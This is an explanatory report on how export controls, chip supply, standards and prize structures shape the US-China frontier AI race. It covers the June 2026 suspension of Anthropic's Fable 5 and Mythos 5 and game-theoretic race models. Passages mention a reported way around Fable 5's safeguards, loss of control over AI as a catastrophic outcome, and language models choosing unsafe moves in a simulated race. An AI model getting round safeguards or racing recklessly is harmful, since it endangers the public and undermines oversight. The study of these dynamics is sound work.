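# Shaping the conditions of AI competition: how governments and firms influence a technology race without directing the developers

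## What shaping an AI race means

A few organisations, most of them private firms in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial-intelligence models. These frontier developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, and both countries' governments treat their progress as a matter of national power. People usually call this contest a race, though some object to the comparison. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likens it to a marathon to put AI to use rather than a sprint to invent the most advanced system.

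A government worried about a particular training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, can order the developer to stop. Or it can change the price of the chips the run needs, through a tax, a subsidy or a limit on supply, and leave the developer to decide whether to go ahead, shrink the run, wait, or look for a cheaper method. The order is direct control, because the government decides what the developer does. Licences, binding caps and state ownership are also direct control. The price change is an example of shaping the terrain, which means that the government alters the conditions of competition and the developer still makes the decision. The metaphor comes from Tim Hwang, who used it more narrowly in 2020 to mean steering research towards kinds of AI that suit democracies. In this report, a lever is any condition of competition that an outside party can change.

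### Where influence shades into control

The United States used both approaches in 2026 and based both on export-control law, so a measure's legal form does not reliably show which approach it takes.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The department readmitted a list of trusted partners on 26 June and, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. The directive was formally an export restriction,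 but in effect the government decided whether a company could offer a product, which is direct control of release, though not of training.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the details. The rule compels chip sellers and data-centre operators, but not Chinese AI developers, who can train and publish whatever they like with the chips they have. It therefore controls sellers directly but only changes the conditions in which developers make decisions. This report is concerned with the developers' decisions.

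Other measures, by contrast, are voluntary in law but hard to refuse in practice. A safety standard can bind firms without a statute if large customers, insurers or cloud providers will deal only with firms that meet it. Governments can also make requests instead of issuing orders. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. Its compliance is difficult to call a free choice so soon after the Anthropic case. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes how individual enforcement decisions can become precedents that accumulate until they work like an unwritten rule.

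The distinction between shaping and directing also weakens when a measure is extreme. If a measure cuts off a developer's entire chip supply, the developer has little freedom left to decide about a training run. A workable test is whether the developer still has more than one practical option. Most chip controls so far pass this test, since Chinese developers have kept releasing competitive models under them.

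### What a developer needs

Every lever acts on something developers need. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and describes initial training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

| Input | What a developer does when it runs short |
|---|---|
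| Compute (chips, data centres and electricity) | Trains smaller models or fewer of them, and serves fewer users |
| Data | Pays more for it, generates artificial data, or accepts a model that is weak on thinly covered subjects |
| Algorithms (methods of training and running models) | Spends more compute to reach the same result |
| Skilled people | Tests fewer ideas at once and leans on work that others have published |
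| Money | Places smaller bets and drops projects that pay off late |
| Customers | Loses revenue, feedback from use, and its best argument to investors |

A shortage affects some stages of development more than others. Bengio and colleagues note that initial training is the stage most sensitive to policies on computing resources and training data, while data labelling and some later refinement depend on large amounts of human labour, and therefore on wages and the rules for hiring contractors across borders. Developers also need computing power after training, and newer "reasoning" systems use more of it per query because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving customers of its current one.

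The inputs can also partly replace one another. Better algorithms let developers do more with scarce chips, and money buys data and people. This makes the effect of any single intervention hard to predict, and means a shortage that looks crippling on paper may prove expensive but manageable.

### Who competes at the end of 2026

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest drivers of American AI innovation. Private money dominates, with more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024, by his figures, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value above $1 trillion, according to Miller in *The chip war's next battleground*.

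Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). They have released many of their models with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. They also compete hard on price. In the autumn of 2026, DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at $3.96 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), while Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

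Developers depend on chip suppliers, led by Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own chips. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative, and the foundry SMIC manufactures its processors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power through their clouds, and the roles overlap. Microsoft's cloud has offered a DeepSeek model to its customers. Amazon's cloud sells access to Anthropic's models, and Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June directive.

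Segal argues that China's Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it. The US government's relations with AI firms are less settled. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

The size of the gap between the United States and China depends on what is measured. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%. The two countries' finished models look much closer. Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the Global Times, put the best American model 2.7%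 ahead in March 2026 on the Arena ratings, which are based on which answers users prefer. More recently, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These figures do not contradict one another, because a rating gap does not convert into months, but a government's view of whether its policies were working would depend heavily on which figure it watched.

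### Pace, direction and position

Three outcomes matter when judging a lever. Pace is how fast development goes. Direction is the kind of technology being developed, such as whether it is cheap or expensive to run, open or closed, and easy or hard to inspect. Position is who is ahead. Advocates often speak as if a policy that has the intended effect on one of these will also have the intended effect on the others, but frequently it doesn't.

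Chip controls show the conflict best. They are meant to keep the United States ahead by making compute scarce in China, and their immediate effect on a Chinese developer is presumably to slow it down. But a state that fears dependence on a rival's chips has a reason to spend more on AI and on its own chip industry. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that Beijing was expanding and accelerating its investment while the controls were in force. If that spending succeeds, two chip industries will be racing each other with more total effort than before, and everyone may move faster even if the United States keeps its lead. It is unclear how much of the Chinese spending the controls caused, since Beijing had its own reasons to invest. The growing American share of new computing power is consistent with the view that the controls protect the US lead, but it could also be explained by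 American firms having more money.

The same controls also affect the direction of development, in ways Washington did not intend. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026), a piece on an investor's site that draws on Epoch AI and other researchers, reports that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into each system and using far more electricity. It also cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips.

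Slowing one's own developers also creates a conflict between safety and competitive position. Critics of the June directive argued that it gave Chinese developers time to close the gap. Whatever its effect on safety, the shutdown weakened the country's position, at least for eighteen days. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, contends that American efforts to slow China also put a global framework for AI safety at risk. If so, gaining position this way undermines agreements that might have slowed development everywhere.

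A country's position in an AI race depends on what counts as winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguishes rival ideas of victory within the American government. People who expect AI to decide wars will want to withhold chips and models, while those who see it as a market to dominate will want to sell them and will regard losing a Chinese customer to Huawei as a defeat. On the second view, chip controls weaken the American position they are meant to protect.

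### Why anyone would choose the indirect route

The simplest reason to shape a race rather than direct its developers is lack of authority. The US government cannot order DeepSeek to stop a training run, but it can restrict what Nvidia ships. Private firms have even less authority. They cannot command a rival or a foreign customer, though a dominant supplier can set terms. In November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, as Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports.

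The US government's legal authority over domestic developers is uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq, the Commerce Department had for years held that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the June directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive was not based on a transparent statutory process.

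Governments also know too little about which training runs are dangerous to stop the right ones. Segal judges that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and Bengio and colleagues find the gap widest for systems that companies use internally and never release. In the June episode, the government believed that it had learned of a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders had little means of settling the question. Changing the price or supply of chips does not require officials to make such a judgement about a particular model, but it affects harmless and dangerous projects alike. This is presumably why the November rule excludes computing used solely for commercial recommendation systems.

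A chip rule angers fewer American voters than an order that shuts off a service they use. By Anthropic's account, the directive amounted to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the government was visibly responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had no quarrel with extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The effects of a chip rule are more diffuse and fall largely abroad, although American firms also lose sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had largely conceded the Chinese market.

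Indirect influence has less certain results than directing developers, because a developer that can still make its own decisions will look for a way round the obstacle and use it. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, but Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that those rules arguably did not prevent Chinese companies from renting the same chips in third countries. The United States did not close that route until November 2026. The new rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are more likely to pass chips on. Smuggling may be substantial, although the evidence is thin. An opinion piece, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), alleges that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips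 reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

Developers can also adapt without forbidden hardware. They can spread a training run over several smaller data centres, or use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading system. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself carry a developer past the frontier. But it can keep a follower close behind, and limits on chip shipments do little to prevent it.

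## What makes developers race: models and an experiment

Anyone who wants to change the conditions of a race needs to know which conditions make developers hurry. Most accounts start from the trade-off between speed and safety. A developer has limited chips, staff and money, and whatever it uses to make a model less dangerous it can't use to finish sooner. A developer without rivals would balance the two according to its own impatience and view of the danger, but one with rivals also risks losing the lead if it takes an extra month to be careful. If they all reason this way, they may all end up less careful than any of them would like.

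Researchers have little data on how developers decide whether to race, so they have mostly used mathematical models and, recently, a game played by paid volunteers. Neither method can establish that real laboratories behave the same way, but both can suggest which conditions would matter most if they did, including a few that are not obvious.

### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster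 with probability 1 − s. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other team's AI is used.

The model also includes a measure of how much teams mind losing, called enmity (e). When e = 0, a team is as content with a rival's success as with its own, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team cares about the identity of the winner to degree e. On the other side, the team has made its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and with n equal teams that happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss balance, at

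s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A larger µ means more, because differences in skill then decide the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

For example, suppose µ = 2, so that the possible gap in capability is twice the possible gap in caution, and suppose enmity is complete. Two teams would then choose complete safety, while five would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If those five teams minded losing half as much, the chance would drop to 20%.

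Surprisingly, giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams and the same µ and e, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anything, 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so it is less careful when its rival is close. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill counts for little and enmity is low. They also found that when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill counts for enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

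Taken literally, the public case favours policies that widen the leader's lead, such as chip controls on a distant second. But this depends on the assumption that a losing team can't cause a disaster. If a laboratory that is behind can also build something dangerous, its carelessness matters too, and giving the leader a comfortable lead reduces only part of the risk. The paper also acknowledges that secrecy interferes with the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

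### Short races and long ones

In that model each team decides once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds and uses evolutionary game theory, in which players change their behaviour by copying others who do well. Players who skip precautions avoid their cost and move s times as fast (s now stands for speed), but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

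When the final prize is close and large, the outcome depends on the probability that skipping precautions causes a setback. If everyone skips precautions, everyone finishes s times sooner but keeps the gains only if no setback occurs, so the group does better when everyone is careful once that probability exceeds 1 − 1/s. Caution spreads through copying only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because a reckless player who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, players skip precautions and the group benefits. Between the thresholds, players face a dilemma because they drift into recklessness even though the group would do better being careful. Above 78%, they are careful without a regulator. With more than two players, the dilemma extends to higher probabilities and the range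 of voluntary caution disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless player who wins.

In a long race, income from each round outweighs the distant prize, so speed matters much less and the chance of being found out matters more. Han and colleagues conclude that in some long races with low risk, a regulator should encourage more risk-taking. That advice should be applied to frontier AI with caution, because their measure of welfare averages the players' own payoffs. Most of the results held in a variant where the racers share one another's setbacks, but that variant does not account for harm to people outside the race.

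Who competes with whom also matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran the same game on networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). On regular grids, where every player has the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. On networks where a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe play fell under almost all the conditions they tried, in both short and long races. They suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a well-connected minority and let its behaviour spread. However, their simulations had between 100 and about 1,000 players, and imitation may not work the same way among half a dozen frontier developers.

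### The price of one more month

These models show the direction of each effect but little about its size. In the November 2026 working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify how much each force contributes. He took several of his numbers from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumed others, and fitted the rest. He describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe.

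The scenario covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories race during this period, each using half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. At that speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI.

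Delay has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety research adds knowledge over time, so a slower laboratory is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of each level. Under Gan's assumptions, the first effect is larger. If safety research added no knowledge, delay would only increase exposure, and laboratories would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

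He measures the net benefit as the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period). At full racing speed the value is about 8.3%, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to roughly 73%. The value shrinks as laboratories slow down, because earlier months of delay have already removed much of the danger.

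If all three laboratories decide together to wait a month, none gains or loses ground, and the only cost is that profits arrive a month later. Gan sets that cost at r = 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. Under a common rule, the laboratories therefore keep waiting as long as each additional month removes at least 0.25% of hazard.

A laboratory that decides alone still loses the full 0.25% by delaying, but it slows only one of three sources of danger, so it gets a third of the hazard reduction that a common delay would bring. Its delay also protects its two rivals, but it has no reason to count that benefit. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. It triples the hurdle to 0.75%.

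The contest for the prize comes on top. The prize is what a laboratory gains by ending up as the commercial leader, beyond what it would be worth anyway. In the model, each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by a fixed factor, whose size depends on a number k. With k = 7.5% a month, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. The prize makes up a share p of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. For one of three level laboratories, arriving a month sooner is then worth k × (N − 1) × p / N, or 2.5%, in better odds. Adding the 0.25% for earlier profits gives 2.75%. Since the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard, the value of a month has to be three times that before it will wait. In general, with N laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts another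 month of delay only if the hazard saved is at least

N × r + k × (N − 1) × p.

For three laboratories this comes to 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Changing the number of laboratories also changes p. Gan assumes a prize worth three times what each laboratory is worth without it, so the prize's share of the total is 3/5 with two laboratories and 3/7 with four. The hurdle is 0.5% + 7.5% × 0.6 = 5.0% with two laboratories and 1.0% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7, or about 10.6%, with four. With three laboratories and a contest half as decisive (k = 3.75%), the hurdle is 0.75% + 3.75% = 4.5%.

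| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three laboratories, speed wins no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three laboratories, contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Two laboratories | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
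| Four laboratories | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |

The research share under the common rule is very small, but the industry still finishes within six years because compute doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share eventually allows a great deal of research. Few governments would tolerate such a wait. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, its best result is arrival at 30 months with a 47% probability of catastrophe. Halving the decisiveness of the contest achieves about the same result without any rule on speed.

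The rows with two and four laboratories rest on a convenient assumption, that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many laboratories there are. If each newcomer instead brings its own full helping of danger, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three laboratories and further entry need not make each one race harder. Total risk still rose with every added laboratory in the cases Gan ran, from one to five. (A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, which he cites, reaches a related result by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms.)

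### How much of the race is about winning

Gan's main finding is that the contest explains most of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and a common rule, but its share depends on which cause is removed first. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed no longer helped, the probability would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. If each laboratory instead first had to count all the hazard its own research creates, with the contest unchanged, the hurdle would drop to 2.75%, laboratories would use 3.1% of their compute for capability research, and the probability would fall to 33%. The contest would then account for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%.

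The two answers differ so much because the two forces, the prize and the disregard for danger, multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. This is rather encouraging for policy, since in the model either force does much less harm without the other. Shrinking the prize, or making developers answerable for the danger they create, could have a large effect on its own.

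The result is partly circular, as Gan acknowledges. He assumed that laboratories spend half their compute on capability research and chose k so that the model would produce that share, without observing whether a prize was the cause. The contest had to account for whatever spending impatience and the hazard externality could not explain, and at a 75% probability of catastrophe they could explain very little. The finding is therefore that if laboratories face a danger this large, assess it correctly, and still race this fast, something like a prize must be driving them.

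The argument weakens quickly if the danger is smaller. At a full-speed probability of 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger force. Below about 11.8%, the contest is not needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality alone would push laboratories past it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10%, though his figure should be higher because the survey figures are not conditional on a fast takeoff. But laboratories act on the danger they believe in. If the people who run frontier developers hold views close to the survey medians, removing the prize would slow them much less than the table suggests, and persuading them of the danger might slow them more.

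Other results concern specific interventions. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, each would feel safer and raise its capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, the most the rule allows. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed. Laboratories also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain across the improvements Gan tried. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower risk somewhat without ending the race.

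Publication has a stronger effect, at least in its ideal form. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's technology together, bringing forward the shared danger and the shared profits in equal proportion. Both parts of the incentive to race would disappear, and laboratories would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, publication is delayed, leaves some research private and reaches foreign rivals. Gan treats the result as a benchmark rather than a proposal.

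One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, presumably because they now have only each other to beat. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about 27% of what the common rule would achieve. The rivals' slowdown also depends on the size of the prize. If one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals slow when the prize is large compared with what a laboratory is worth without it and speed up when it is small, and Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold between the two responses.

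The model leaves out much that would matter in practice. Each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so none reacts to a rival's breakthrough or speeds up near the end. The model also omits income from customers during the race, which a real developer needs to keep going. Laboratories cannot hide their progress, and Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make slowing down together harder to sustain. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint value. It doesn't count what the public would lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to go slower still, or what the public would lose by waiting, which is a reason to go faster.

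### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put volunteers from an online recruitment platform into a small version of such a race. They paired the volunteers, each of whom played a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each.

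Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner, or a player who tied, might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who won by choosing Unsafe every time had a 10% chance of keeping the winnings.

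The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. But participants in the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and their choices among gambles did not predict how they played. The similar rates are also hard to reconcile with the evolutionary theory behind the study. In a reconstruction of the theory's main version, unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%.

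The 10% group was added after the first results had departed from the predictions, and it behaved differently from the other two groups. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. According to a figure caption, this group chose Unsafe less often than the others, but the signs of the reported statistics and the discussion imply that it chose Unsafe more often. The second reading makes more sense, though this is a guess.

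After finding nothing in the planned comparisons, the researchers looked at how play unfolded over 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. In one of the researchers' simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round more than doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe next. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

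The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but whether this result was statistically significant depended on whether the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048 in one version, p = 0.113 in the other). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates, if anything, point the other way. The game's rules may also have produced some of the pattern. A loser never faced the setback and kept the points from each round, so a player who was badly behind could choose Unsafe at almost no risk.

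Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and don't prove that one choice caused the next. Every participant also had exactly one rival, so the study can't show how people would have played without competition. The risk was private, too. An Unsafe choice couldn't destroy another player's winnings, so the game lacked the hazard externality, one of the two forces in Gan's model. Still, the experiment suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the odds. If developers behave similarly, their beliefs about rivals' safety practices may matter more than a modest change in the penalty they face.

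Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later ran the same race with seven language models and compared the first five rounds with the human data. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and the models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Most of the models kept to a narrow set of behaviours, while human play was varied. The main predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

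In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the human study would suggest. The effect reversed when its instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and relabelling the choices with neutral letters could change how it played. The repetition therefore neither confirms nor undermines the human result. It is mainly a reason not to substitute language models for people or companies in such studies.

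### Which lever moves which quantity

Most of the quantities in these models correspond at least loosely to something a government or firm can change. Armstrong and colleagues make some of these connections themselves, such as when they recommend research into kinds of AI where cutting corners gives a developer little advantage. Other connections are a matter of interpretation, particularly those involving chips and people, which the models represent only as a stock of compute or a level of capability.

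| Lever | Quantity it moves | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compute available for research; the gap between leader and follower | Less compute means later arrival. A wider gap makes the leader more careful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the follower may take more risks |
| People | Each team's capability, and through it the same gap | Staff who move from the leader to a close rival narrow the gap, which makes the leader less careful |
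| Information | What teams know about one another; the chance that others discover unsafe work | Knowing rivals' capabilities usually raises the danger. Likely discovery discourages unsafe work in long races. Full and instant publication removes the incentive to race in Gan's model |
| Standards | The share of effort that goes into safety | Risk falls, but laboratories respond by racing faster and lose part of the gain |
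| Prizes | The prize's share of industry value (p), how much an early arrival decides the contest (k), and how much teams mind losing (e) | A smaller or less decisive prize lowers the hurdle for waiting. The effect is weak if developers think the danger is small |
| Research funding | How much safety a month of work buys; how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners | Better safety research lowers risk, with about a third or less of the gain lost to faster racing. Technologies that reward corner-cutting less make every team more careful |

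## Access to computing power

Compute is the easiest input for outsiders to influence because, although models of racing treat it as a single number, it consists of machines that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and connect to a power supply. A chip can be in only one place at a time, whereas a training method can be emailed across a border and used by any number of developers at once. Only a handful of firms can make good chips, and customs officers can count them, at least roughly.

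The supply chain starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC use these machines to manufacture processors for Nvidia and other designers. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Data-centre operators link thousands of processors into clusters, where developers train models and run them for customers.

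| Stage | Main suppliers | What a government or supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML; American and Japanese toolmakers | Refuse to sell machines, spare parts or maintenance |
| Manufacturing | TSMC and Samsung; SMIC in China | Limit which designers a foundry may work for |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Restrict sales to foreign chipmakers |
| Processors | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon; Huawei in China | License or tax exports; choose among customers |
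| Clusters | Cloud companies and other data-centre operators | Speed up or delay grid connections; check who the tenants are |
| Training and daily use | Cloud companies that rent out computing time | Subsidise the rent or refuse the customer |

Interventions early in the chip supply chain take effect slowly but last. If ASML refuses to sell a chipmaking machine, the buyer's country keeps the chips it already has, but its factories can make fewer advanced chips for years. A cloud company can cut off a customer within days, but the customer can start looking for another provider just as quickly.

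Renting computing power also makes it harder to restrict access by controlling where chips go. A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving any of them, and this gap has shaped much of the recent history of export controls.

### Rules and workarounds from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule also covered computers containing such chips and some of the equipment used to make the chips, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A later notice from the bureau describes the aim as limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

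The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links but nearly the same processing power. A year later the bureau dropped the limit on links and judged chips by their total processing power and their processing power relative to size, which ruled out both products. Nvidia then designed the H20, which did far fewer calculations per second but had plenty of fast memory, so it was weak for training but good for running finished models.

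Chinese companies adapted by renting chips in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this covered a foreign data centre that only rented its chips to such an entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips.

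In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of certain high-bandwidth memory. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled the parameters of closed AI models and gave most companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allies had protested against the rule, and the administration promised a replacement, which was issued eighteen months later.

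Policy on individual chips changed just as abruptly. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December, after reaching an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200. The H200 was much stronger than the H20 but roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

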